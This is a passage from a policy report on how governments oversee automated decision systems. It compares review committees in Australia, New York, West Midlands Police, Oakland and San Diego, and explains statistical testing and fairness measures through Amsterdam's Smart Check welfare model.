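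The memorandum gives the board a coordinating role and does not require it to approve each system. Less senior officials can accept the risks, and other staff can carry out the independent review of high-impact uses. A federal benefits model could therefore go live without the full board discussing it.

A draft policy that the State of Oregon sent to its agencies for comment proposes a committee of state officials, chaired by the state's chief information officer. The committee would lack the independence that outside members provide, and because it would be advisory, it could not stop a system.

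| | Australian federal committee | New South Wales committee | US agency boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | Six federal officials | Twelve, ten of them from outside the state government | Agency officials, with outside experts as needed |
| **Chair** | Chief executive of the Digital Transformation Agency | A professor and former Human Rights Commissioner | Deputy secretary or equivalent |
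| **What brings a system to it** | High residual risk, or the agency's own choice | A high or critical rating | No automatic trigger |
| **Power to stop a system** | None | None | Through the chair's authority in the agency |
| **Role after launch** | Serious incidents, once the agency has responded | A new referral if a repeated assessment gives a high or critical rating | Set by each agency |

### What the design choices cost

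Outside members have less reason to protect a project, but they usually know less about the service. A tax official may know that a data field is often wrong or that caseworkers ignore a certain warning, which an academic who has only read the agency's papers may never find out. Outside experts can also have commercial interests. Western Australia excludes members with conflicts from commercially sensitive discussions or makes other arrangements with them. A mixed committee would combine both kinds of knowledge, provided the officials did not review their own projects.

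A committee that reviews a system at the design stage can have it changed cheaply but has no test results to examine. If it waits until just before launch, it can examine the results, but by then the agency may have signed a contract and announced a date. The committee could meet the agency at both stages, but this would take more time and would be practical only if few systems were sent to it.

Members also need enough information to question the agency's claims. New South Wales says its new framework has cut assessment time from days to less than 30 minutes. That makes sense for a tool that sorts office documents, but a committee would learn little about a fraud model from 30 minutes of answers. Members would also need the required reviews and, preferably, the test data.

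A committee cannot see code or data that the agency has no right to see, so the contract with the supplier has to provide access. Mushkani's doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI* (Université de Montréal, 2026), recommends contracts that give a city and independent reviewers access to data, models, logs and the supplier's staff. Some suppliers would probably charge more for this or decide not to bid. A committee would also need people who can test the system.

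Publication may also make agencies less frank about a system's weaknesses, since their answers could appear in the press. Western Australia forbids members to release the Board's views or documents without the chair's explicit agreement. This may encourage candour, but it also removes an advisory body's main source of pressure, because an agency that rejects confidential advice does not have to defend its decision in public. A committee could publish its recommendations and the agency's reply, and withhold only security details and trade secrets.

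A committee's authority after launch matters because conditions change. In the invented city, a redesigned application form made the model flag ten times as many claims, and a committee could not have seen this when it reviewed the old form. New South Wales agencies must repeat the assessment when a system's features, data or purpose change, so an agency would have to reassess the model if it recognised the new form as such a change. The Australian federal committee would have to wait until the agency had dealt with the incident. This leaves staff free to restore payments, but it also means the committee cannot influence the response and first hears about the failure from the agency responsible for it.

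### Laux's proposal for institutionalised distrust

All these designs rely on committee members doing their job well. Johann Laux of the University of Oxford argues in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) that people who oversee AI may lack competence or have harmful incentives, so governments should plan for them to fail when designing oversight. Democracies already plan for politicians to fail by holding elections at fixed intervals and letting courts overrule them.

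Laux adapts six principles from democratic theory, mainly for human oversight under the EU's AI Act, but they can also apply to review committees. Overseers should justify their decisions, serve for limited periods and decide collectively. Each institution should have limited powers, and its work should be transparent. People should also be able to challenge decisions in court and hold the overseers accountable.

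Western Australia's Board follows some of them. It decides by consensus and has a narrow role. But its terms of reference set no limit on how long members serve, do not require agencies to justify rejecting its advice, and keep documents confidential unless the chair agrees to release them. A court would probably have little to review, because the Board's advice does not change anyone's legal position.

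Laux's principles come from theory, not from a comparison of committees that follow them with committees that do not. They can also conflict. Short terms make it harder for an agency to win members over, but members then leave just as they have learned how the service works. Collective decisions reduce the effect of one person's bias but make it harder to say who was at fault. A committee could reduce this last problem by recording each member's vote, though a consensus rule discourages this.

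### Review by residents

Experts can estimate how many honest applicants a model will flag, but they have no special authority to decide how many are acceptable. In the example above, the benefits model stops nearly two legitimate payments for each fraudulent one. Deciding whether that is fair requires a value judgment, and the people who might lose their payments have a strong claim to be heard.

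Mushkani proposes standing panels of residents, which he calls deliberative cells, to oversee AI that cities use to plan and manage public space. Each panel would have 12 to 18 members, selected by the city to reflect its population, plus a few seats for interested groups. City staff would advise without voting, and an independent facilitator would run the meetings. The city would pay members and provide childcare and translation so that people with little money or time could take part. The panels would meet quarterly, with extra sessions if complaints accumulated or the system's behaviour changed.

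The panel's power depends on the stage of the project. When the city is first defining the problem, the panel can block the project if the plan does not rule out unacceptable uses, gives residents no way to challenge the system, or reduces disputed values to a single score without justification. Once a pilot is running, the panel can recommend that the city suspend the system, narrow its use or reverse the launch. A committee of the elected council authorises high-impact systems, and an independent office hears appeals.

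This arrangement gives residents the most power when a project is easiest to stop, but they can only make recommendations after launch, when the best evidence of harm appears. Mushkani also refers several times to the panels' "pause authority", although under his division of powers they can only recommend a pause. A city that adopted the plan would have to decide, before the first dispute, whether the panels can order one.

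The evidence so far comes from work with residents in Montréal. In one study, 28 residents gave interviews, then rated and ranked images of streets and held discussions in small groups. Structured discussion brought their views closer on some criteria but did not remove disagreement. Mushkani concludes that panels should record disagreements and the reasons for them instead of forcing a consensus. The study suggests that residents can discuss such questions productively, but it cannot show that a city would follow their advice. Mushkani acknowledges that nobody has yet followed the proposal through a city's full cycle of buying, running, correcting and retiring a system.

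His proposal covers planning and design, and he says systems close to law enforcement would need further safeguards. Members of a benefits panel would need to understand fraud rates and might see personal information, and claimants might be reluctant to join a panel run by the city that pays them.

### Should a committee be able to say no?

The main argument for advisory committees is that the agency should remain responsible. Lucy Poole, a deputy chief executive at the Digital Transformation Agency, said the federal committee was not meant to replace agencies' accountability for their systems. An agency knows its service, controls the budget and has to deal with the results. If a committee had to approve each system, the agency could point to that approval after something went wrong. Committee members would also have a reason to be too cautious, since people would blame them for a harmful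 system but seldom for delaying a useful one.

This argument works only if someone holds the agency responsible for how it treats the advice. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Internal review and next steps* requires an agency to consider an external reviewer's recommendations and decide which to implement, so an agency that considers them and implements none has still followed the guidance. In the benefits example, the agency would save the wages of seven or eight officials by rejecting the Board's recommendation, while 1,470 honest applicants a month would suffer the consequences. The agency's formal responsibility would help them only if a court, an ombudsman or a minister acted on it.

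Agencies may still take a committee's advice seriously. Brookes reported in *NSW govt to refresh AI framework* that the New South Wales committee approved a dozen projects in its first year, all of which needed changes first. This suggests the agencies valued the committee's approval, although the changes may have been small.

An agency's own assessment largely determines whether a case reaches the federal or the New South Wales committee, so giving a committee more power over projects also gives agencies more reason to rate them just below the threshold. If a government gave its committee a veto without checking the ratings, the committee could end up reviewing fewer systems. The government would also need to give the committee a legal basis for overruling the officials the law assigns to make the decision.

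Governments can also give a review committee's advice more weight without giving the committee a veto. In Canada, outside experts review systems at the highest risk level, and a committee of ministers decides whether to approve them. A government could instead let an agency reject advice only if its head publishes the reasons before launch. For the benefits model, the head would have to sign a statement that the agency had chosen to stop about 1,470 honest payments a month instead of paying for the checks. The agency would remain responsible but could no longer ignore the advice in private.

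Legislation can settle some questions before they reach a committee. Santow, who chairs an advisory committee, has called for better safeguards in a federal bill that would let computers make evaluative decisions about disability support. In the aged-care case, the Australian Senate passed a bill to make the assessment tool support assessors' professional judgement instead of replacing it, but the lower house had not yet passed the bill when iTnews reported on it. The Attorney-General is leading work on a framework to regulate automated decisions in federal agencies. If the law guaranteed officials the power to override the software, a committee would not need a veto to secure that power, and could spend its time checking whether officials had the staff and information to use it.

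## What review committees have achieved

A review committee's record consists of what agencies showed it, what it advised and what they then changed. The changes are the hardest to attribute to the committee, because an agency may drop a poor system for its own reasons or make improvements it had already planned. No study appears to compare similar agencies with and without a committee. The evidence comes from a few cases in which outsiders can trace what happened to the committee's advice, and New York City's is among the best documented.

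### New York's task force

In August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the City Council's technology committee, introduced a bill on the algorithms that city agencies used to target services, impose penalties or guide policing. It would have required agencies to publish the source code and let the public test it. City officials objected that this was impractical, could create security risks and might help people game the systems. A later draft required less, including a public list of systems and their purposes. In December the Council voted 47 to 0 for a version that required no disclosure and only created a task force. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson 2019), a "shadow report" by critics of the process, traces these changes draft by draft.

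The law gave the Automated Decision Systems Task Force 18 months to recommend:

- criteria for choosing which systems need oversight
- a way for people to get an explanation of a decision that a system made or influenced
- a test for whether a system disproportionately affects people of a particular race, age, sex or other protected group
- a way to deal with the harm if it does
- a process for publishing information about each system
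- whether the city could feasibly archive its systems and their data

It covered rule-based programs as well as machine learning, and systems that only assisted an official as well as those that decided alone. But the city did not have to follow the recommendations, and the law did not require it to disclose confidential information.

Mayor Bill de Blasio appointed the members of the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force in May 2018. Its final report (2019) lists 17 members, 11 of them from universities, advocacy groups and other organisations outside the city government. The three co-chairs were all city officials. All the members were volunteers who also had other jobs.

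### The dispute over a list of systems

The members spent much of their first year trying to define an automated decision system. Read literally, the law covered a spreadsheet that adds up a column of figures, if someone used the total to make a decision. Some members wanted a broad definition so that no agency could avoid oversight by arguing that its system didn't qualify. Others thought that rules covering every spreadsheet would be impossible to carry out and would distract the city from the systems that mattered.

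Members from outside the government also wanted to see the systems that the city used. At a Council hearing in April 2019, the task force's chair, Jeff Thamkittikasem, disclosed that the city did not plan to give a list of them to the task force or the public. The co-chairs admitted that the members, who had served for almost eleven months, had not agreed on a definition or examined a single city system.

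Officials argued against showing members real examples because, without an agreed definition, it was hard to know what belonged on a list, and because a system's details might include personal data, security information or a supplier's trade secrets. These are good reasons to protect source code or case files, but much weaker reasons to withhold a system's name and purpose. The law also already allowed the chair to restrict attendance at meetings that dealt with protected information.

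A week after the hearing, the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, published its own chart of known city systems, compiled from press reports and public documents. The chart was incomplete, but it showed that someone could start a list without an agreed definition.

The city eventually worked out a procedure for legal review and showed the members four example systems, from the transport, police, education and fire departments. The task force's report names the departments but does not describe the systems or what members learned from them. Members could not work out from four examples how many systems the city had or which ones affected people most.

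Public consultation ran into the same difficulty. According to Richardson, the chairs ended the public part of the first forum half an hour early, after the audience began to question them, and the task force's website never advertised that summer's community meetings. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force gives a more favourable account, citing livestreamed forums, sessions in all five boroughs and more than 400 recommendations from the public, experts and its own members. It also found that residents had most to say about policy areas they knew; a public list of systems would have helped them find such areas.

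### The official report and the shadow report

The main recommendation in the task force's November 2019 report was a central body to guide agencies' use of automated systems. The body would set priorities, collect information about the most important systems, run a website for questions and develop a way to check for disproportionate effects. The report proposed ranking systems, rather than settling the definition, by features such as their use of personal data, how easy they are to explain, and how serious and lasting their effects might be.

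Ranking was a sensible way to resolve the dispute about spreadsheets, and it resembles Canada's impact levels. But the report included no weights or thresholds. The invented city's benefits model would presumably rank high because it can stop someone's income, yet nothing in the report would prevent an official from ranking it lower.

Much of this vagueness arose because the members recommended only what they could all accept. The report acknowledges that this sometimes meant choosing a general recommendation over a specific one. It left out enforcement powers for the central body because members disagreed about them. On archiving, it mostly described the difficulties.

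Meredith Whittaker, a task force member and co-founder of AI Now, said the report "could have been written without a task force convened", according to WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force* (2019). This is a fair criticism of the recommendations, few of which depend on anything particular to New York's systems. But the members also gave an unusually frank account of their disagreements, which a consultant's report would probably have lacked.

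The critics published their shadow report two weeks later. It shows how specific the task force's recommendations could have been, although it does not answer them point by point because the critics wrote it before seeing the official report. They wanted a public archive that also named the systems an agency had excluded from oversight, with the reasons and a way to challenge them. Suppliers would have to hand over details of their data and tests. An agency would have 20 days to explain an automated decision, or five working days if it concerned something as important as benefits. If a system caused harm and a comparable manual process existed, the agency would have to stop using the system at once.

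An outsider could easily tell whether an agency had met a five-day deadline, but "guidelines and best practices" set no requirement that an agency could fail to meet. The critics, however, did not need any agency's agreement or have to work out the cost. If all 1,470 honest applicants whom the invented city's model wrongly flags each month asked for an explanation, and each took half an hour to write, the city would need about five full-time officials to write them. The applicants would know why their payments had stopped, but they would still have to get them restored.

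The critics also had an interest in how the task force was judged. Rashida Richardson, who edited the shadow report, worked for AI Now and had testified at the hearings, and Whittaker had sat on the task force. The fullest account of the process therefore comes from people who were unhappy with it, but its central facts are reliable because the official report describes the same disputes over definitions, examples and powers.

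### From an algorithms officer to an annual list

On the day the report came out, de Blasio created the post of algorithms management and policy officer by executive order. The task force had asked for an adequately staffed and funded body with expertise in law, data science and community engagement. Richardson dismissed the post as the city's attempt to look as if it had acted, according to Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019). The administration of the next mayor, Eric Adams, cut the post in 2022 and gave its duties to a new Office of Technology and Innovation, according to City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025).

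The city refused to produce a list of its automated systems in 2019, but within a few years it was doing so routinely. A week after the task force reported, Peter Koo, who had led the Council's questioning in April, introduced a bill to make agencies report their automated systems every year. The Council later passed such a law. Agencies now report every algorithmic tool they used in the previous year, and the city's technology office publishes the results.

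The task force deserves only part of the credit for the list. It had recommended reporting on the highest-priority systems, a narrower requirement than the law's. The public argument over access probably did more to bring about the list than the recommendations did, but it would not have happened without task force members who could complain that they had been denied information.

The reports have made some sensitive uses public, including a tool that helps decide which child welfare cases the city reviews, partly from geographic and demographic data. The report for 2025 also shows that at least one agency and four mayoral offices used ChatGPT for work such as drafting emails, according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026). But agencies write the entries themselves, and the public reads them only after the tools are in use.

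### The MyCity chatbot

New York's MyCity chatbot gave advice about city rules and services and did not decide anyone's case, but wrong advice from a government can still be expensive for someone who follows it. When reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested the chatbot in 2024, it told business owners that they could do things that were against the law.

New York City kept its MyCity chatbot running. The city comptroller, an elected auditor, later found that the chatbot appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information. The comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* also concluded that the city had poorly managed the whole MyCity project, a website meant to bring many services together, which had cost $100 million by then.

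Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, announced that month that he would end the chatbot and has since done so. He called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that building its foundations alone cost nearly $600,000 and that its running costs were unclear. Mamdani cited the chatbot as an example of waste while explaining a $12 billion budget gap. Reporters had found the fault and an auditor had confirmed it before Mamdani, a new mayor with no attachment to the project, ended it. A review body with the power to test the chatbot could have asked the reporters' questions before launch.

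The Adams administration published a plan for governing AI in 2023 with 37 goals. Two years later, it said it had "addressed" 35 of them but did not make clear which ones it had completed.

### The 2025 laws

In November 2025 the New York City Council unanimously passed three bills known together as the GUARD Act. They create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which is much closer to what the critics wanted in 2019. According to *City Council establishes new AI oversight office, other AI initiatives* (New York City Council, 2025), the office will analyse agencies' tools, take account of public comments and carry out corrective action. It must also set basic standards for AI that affects the public, and publish a list of the AI systems it has assessed before deployment. The office will also investigate complaints and take over the older reporting law.

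The office will have permanent duties and, at least formally, a say before systems launch, but the law leaves much of the substance for the office to decide. Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Council that the bills did not specify what the standards should be or how to audit a system. John Paul Farmer, a former chief technology officer of the city, asked whether the office would have a real role in approval decisions and work fast enough for agencies.

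The law required the city to set up the office by June 2026, and the city budgeted $1.4 million for six employees. In July, City & State found no sign that the office existed, and City Hall would not give details of its progress. Richardson now works at City Hall as a senior adviser on technology. Jennifer Gutiérrez, the council member behind two of the bills, said she was encouraged by her conversations with Richardson and the city's chief technology officer.

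The Council also passed a bill in December 2025 to create another task force, on how AI affects the city's own employees. It would meet at least twice a year and give staff a formal way to describe their experiences, according to QNS's *Bills outlining civil service protections against artificial intelligence and discrimination* (2025). Staff may notice things that agencies leave out of their reports, such as a tool that nobody checks any more.

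New York State's LOADinG Act lost its accountability requirements before they took effect, much as Vacca's bill lost its disclosure duty. The act's job protections now also cover employees of cities, counties and school districts, according to the Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*. The institute, a think tank that wants government to use more AI, objects mainly to these protections. It reads them as barring an agency from automating a duty its employees now perform, even if nobody loses a job. If that reading is right, the act could do more to keep caseworkers involved in benefits decisions than any review body in the city has done. But it would do so to protect their jobs, and would not require anyone to check whether the decisions were right.

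### West Midlands Police

The data ethics committee of West Midlands Police, the force for Birmingham and the surrounding area, reviews individual projects, whereas New York's task force had to write general policy for every agency. The force and its elected overseer, the police and crime commissioner, set up the committee in 2019, mainly to examine the work of the force's data analytics laboratory. The committee can advise the force to go ahead with a project, to make minor or major changes first, or to drop it. It can also ask for more information. The chief constable makes the final decision.

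The committee publishes its minutes and many of the papers it receives, so outsiders can see the proposal and the objections. In 2019 the Guardian used the committee's notes to report members' concerns about a model that predicted which known offenders would commit more serious crimes.

Its best-known case concerned a machine-learning model called "most serious violence". West Midlands Police led its development with funding from the Home Office, the British interior ministry. The model was meant to predict who would commit a first violent offence with a gun or knife within two years. The developers initially reported accuracy of up to 75%, but after they corrected a coding error in how they had defined the training data, it fell below 20%. In July 2020 the committee unanimously refused to support further development of the model in that form, as Matt Burgess reported in Wired the following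 month. The police had not used the model in operations.

The developers found the error. The committee would have had little chance of finding it by reading papers, because the mistake was in the code and the reported figures looked good. A model that inaccurate would probably have lost support even without the committee. The committee contributed by making the developers return with the corrected figures and by putting its refusal on the public record, which made it harder for the force to revive the model quietly.

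Marion Oswald, a law professor at Northumbria University who chaired the committee, drew on its early work in *A three-pillar approach* (2022). She argued that ethical review needs the support of law, scientific standards and accountability throughout a police force. She and colleagues later published a preliminary study of the committee. Her first-hand knowledge of the discussions is valuable, but she was assessing a committee she had led. The research covers only one force, so it cannot show what that force would have done without a committee.

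A later failure involved a much more ordinary tool, the AI assistant Microsoft Copilot. In 2025 West Midlands Police prepared an intelligence report on the risks of letting supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv attend a match at Aston Villa. The report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told Members of Parliament that the error came from a web search. In January 2026 he corrected this and said that it came from Copilot, and he retired that month.

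It is unclear whether the force had brought Copilot before the committee. Even if it had, members approving the product would not have known that an officer would use it for this report. A prediction model comes to a committee as a project with a budget and a team, but an officer can open an office assistant without submitting a proposal. For such tools, a committee can advise on training and rules of use, but a supervisor has to check the facts in each report.

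### Oakland and San Diego

Two Californian cities give their privacy boards a formal role in approving surveillance technology, whether or not it uses AI. In Oakland, a 2018 ordinance requires city departments to submit an impact report and a proposed use policy to the Privacy Advisory Commission before the city council decides whether to approve the technology. This removes the difficulty that New York's task force faced, because a department that shows the commission nothing cannot lawfully proceed to a vote.

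The council can still reject the commission's advice. In December 2025 Oakland's council approved a contract for cameras from Flock Safety, which makes automatic number-plate readers, over the commission's opposition. The commission had forced a public argument about the cameras before the vote.

San Diego adopted a similar ordinance in 2022. The next year its Privacy Advisory Board opposed a police plan for streetlight cameras with number-plate readers, but the council approved it. In 2024 the council narrowed the ordinance and gave departments more time to seek approval for technology they already used. The city had argued that the original rules covered too many routine tools, as officials in New York had complained about spreadsheets. A backlog of harmless tools takes up a volunteer board's time, but narrowing the ordinance also lets the council decide which tools the board may review,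 and the council is the body that approves them.

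## How a committee can test a system

A committee that sees a proposal, as Oakland's does, still has to find out whether the system works. A supplier's accuracy figure is not enough evidence, because it may come from easier cases than the agency's own. The committee can ask the agency to gather better evidence in five steps: measure how well its staff do the job now, test the system on past cases, run it alongside officials without letting it affect anyone, try it on a limited number of real cases, and keep measuring after launch. The system's mistakes can hurt applicants only in the last two steps, so a system that fails before then should not proceed.

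### The human baseline

A model's error rate means little unless it is compared with the error rate of the caseworkers who do the same job. An agency usually doesn't know how often its caseworkers are wrong, because nobody went back to check the claims they approved. To estimate this, it can draw a random sample of claims, including ones nobody suspected, and have experienced investigators examine each one. It can also give the same claims to two caseworkers separately and count how often they disagree.

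Suppose the invented city does this and finds that caseworkers catch 60% of fraud and wrongly flag 4% of honest claims. Each month they find 600 of the 1,000 frauds and flag 1,960 of the 49,000 honest applicants. The city is considering a model that catches 80% of fraud, as in the earlier committee example, but wrongly flags 10% of honest claims instead of 3%. Compared with the caseworkers, the model would find 200 more frauds and flag 2,940 more honest applicants, or about 15 for each extra fraud. A committee could reasonably reject the model on that basis, but it could not make the comparison without the caseworkers' results.

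The baseline should also cover how long applicants wait and how quickly the agency corrects mistakes. The agency has to take these measurements while caseworkers still work in the ordinary way.

### Tests on past cases

Developers normally train a model on some past cases and test it on others they have set aside. At the rates above, the city's model would produce 800 correct flags and 4,900 false ones a month, so 14% of its 5,700 flags would be right. Checking every flag at half an hour each would take about 19 full-time officials.

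The 14% is low because there are 49 honest claims for every fraudulent one. For half the flags to be right, the model would have to wrongly flag no more than about 1.6% of honest claims.

Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem. The model classifies 44,900 of the 50,000 claims correctly, or about 90%. A program that never flagged anyone would classify 98% correctly but catch no fraud.

The mix of cases in the test can mislead a committee just as badly. If the developers test the model on 1,000 fraudulent and 1,000 honest claims, it produces 800 correct flags and 100 false ones, so 89% of its flags are right. In service, where a smaller share of claims is fraudulent, only 14% of the same model's flags are right. Members should ask what share of the test cases were fraudulent and have the agency recalculate the results for the share it expects in practice.

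Past cases also reflect the habits of the people who handled them. An agency knows the outcome only for claims that somebody chose to investigate. If investigators checked one group more closely, they probably found more errors in that group's claims, and a test that treats their findings as the truth will give a higher score to a model that repeats the pattern.

### The rule of three

A small test can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose the city tries a system on 300 randomly chosen claims and finds no errors. The true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, which is three divided by the number of cases tested (the "rule of three"). At 50,000 claims a month, that would mean 500 wrong decisions every month.

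The rule follows from a calculation. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent cases without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5%, a common cut-off in statistics, and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. A system with an error rate above 1% would therefore have less than a 1 in 20 chance of getting through 300 cases without an error. The city would need 3,000 cases without an error to lower the limit to 0.1%, or 50 wrong decisions a month.

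The limit applies only to cases like those in the test. If 30 of the 300 claims came from people who applied on paper, the limit for paper applicants is about 10%. A random sample of 300 would contain only about six fraudulent claims, too few to estimate how much fraud the system misses.

### Unequal errors between groups

A low overall error rate can conceal a high one for some people. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* defines four measures that an agency can compare between groups:

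- Statistical parity asks whether the model flags the same share of each group.
- The false positive rate is the share of honest applicants whom the model wrongly flags.
- The false discovery rate is the share of flagged applicants who turn out to be honest.
- The false positive share is the share of all applicants, honest or not, whom the model wrongly flags.

These measures can conflict. Suppose the invented city's applicants belong to two groups with different rates of fraud, and the model catches 80% of fraud and wrongly flags 10% of honest claims in both:

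| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Fraudulent applications | 600 (1.5%) | 400 (4%) |
| Correct flags | 480 | 320 |
| False flags | 3,940 | 960 |
| Share of the group flagged | 11.1% | 12.8% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False discovery rate | 89% | 75% |
| False positive share | 9.9% | 9.6% |

Honest applicants are equally likely to be wrongly flagged in either group, but a flag is much less reliable in Group A. The city could try to make flags equally reliable by cutting the false flags in Group A to 1,440. Even if the model missed no more fraud as a result, it would then wrongly flag 3.7% of honest applicants in Group A and 10% in Group B.

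When fraud rates differ between groups, no imperfect model can equalise the false positive rate, the share of fraud caught and the false discovery rate all at once. A more accurate model can still narrow several gaps together, so Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, slightly overstates the problem when it says that reducing one bias always increases another.

The choice of measure depends on which harm the agency most wants to spread evenly. The false positive rate matters most to honest applicants, because it is their risk of a needless investigation. The false discovery rate matters more to investigators, who need flags to be equally reliable whoever the applicant is. A committee should make the agency choose a measure before the test, because otherwise the agency can pick whichever one makes its model look best.

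### Trial runs and pilots

A model that does well on old files can fail on new ones because forms, rules and applicants change. A committee can check for this with a trial in which the system scores each new claim, but officials decide it as usual without seeing the score. Investigators then examine the claims where the model and the officials disagreed. They also need to examine a random sample of the claims where they agreed, since both can be wrong about the same claim.

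In a pilot, the system affects real cases, but only for a limited time and a limited number of people. The city could assign claims at random to the model or to caseworkers and compare their results over the same weeks. It should also write down in advance which results would end the pilot, and have an official check every flag before payment stops.

Pilots are often too small for what agencies want to learn from them. At the city's fraud rate, a pilot of 1,600 claims would contain about 32 fraudulent ones. If the model caught 26 of them, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 65% to 91%.

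### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a welfare model called Smart Check more thoroughly than most cities do, and it disclosed enough for outsiders to retrace the work. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw examined several versions of the model and reported on them in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

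Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. At the time, a caseworker read every welfare application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to select the applications instead, so that investigators would look into fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to spare people debts, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

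Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a machine-learning model that lets staff see which facts raised a score. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as previous benefits, assets and the number of registered addresses, but not gender or nationality. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigations department.

The system could flag an application for a benefit but could not refuse it. In the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city said that one employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate it and a third would make the decision.

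#### The clients' objections

In late 2021 the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, which had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running every applicant's personal data through a model was disproportionate. It also objected to the use of applicants' year of birth and to the lack of democratic control, according to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform.

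The city removed age and some other variables but continued the project. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved the model. The Participation Council stopped taking part.

The council members' main objection was political. They questioned whether the city should score all applicants to find a few, and better test results would not have settled that. The elected city council could have debated the question, but councillors heard of the project only in March 2023, shortly before the pilot.

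#### The bias in the first model

The city first ran Smart Check on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports later obtained the counts for each group and calculated how the original model had treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
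| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |

Amsterdam had chosen to equalise the false positive share, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. The gap was wider on the false positive rate, with applicants who had done nothing wrong 70% more likely to be flagged if they were not Dutch. Dutch applicants fared worse on the false discovery rate. The model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

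The city also checked its caseworkers for errors, which agencies rarely do before they deploy a model. The caseworkers' errors showed the opposite bias, affecting Dutch applicants and women more often.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to Western applicants whose files had warranted investigation and to non-Western applicants whose files had not, and less weight to the other cases. In the retest, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model also selected cases 20% more accurately than caseworkers did.

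The correction also widened the gap in the false discovery rate and increased the excess of wrong flags among full-time parents, a group the city had not checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women. An agency can test for bias against combinations of traits, such as migrant status and sex, but each combination covers fewer cases, so the results are less certain.

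#### The pilot and the decision to stop

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Smart Check flagged more people than the old process had but was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias also reversed, as the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

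Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries, so the model flagged too many people when used on ordinary applicants. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain than the excess flags.

Chance may account for part of the gap. Suppose the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. That is 22% more women than men, but a gap at least that large would appear about 15% of the time even if the model treated both groups alike. The real numbers may have been stronger or weaker evidence. But Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said only that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, which is a weaker claim than saying the model discriminated.

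The accounts of the pilot disagree about how well the model performed and whether it replaced the old selection method. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports published the counts behind its less favourable verdict, which makes that verdict easier to check, although the city had trouble reproducing some of its own earlier results. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old selection. The register entry fits Lighthouse Reports' account better, because it describes staff checking applications after the model had labelled them. If the model did replace the old selection, the city had no human results from the same months to compare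 with the model's.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project. De Koning's team had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. De Zwart had advised the city to stop, arguing that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. The city council agreed with Groot Wassink the following April. Amsterdam estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

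The decision was reasonable on this evidence, since the model had shown no clear advantage to justify its risks. But it returned applicants to a process that the city had also found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the decision "a bit like no decision". In 2024 Groot Wassink told the council in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen* that the city would try adding random checks to the ones staff start when something looks suspicious. Comparing the two should help show whether bias affects whom staff choose to check. Random checks before 2019 would also have given Smart Check a better baseline and fairer training data.

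The register entry now lists the model as out of use. It still includes the city's pre-pilot claims that Smart Check treated groups more equally than staff did and chose cases better, but it omits the pilot's results.

### Monitoring after launch

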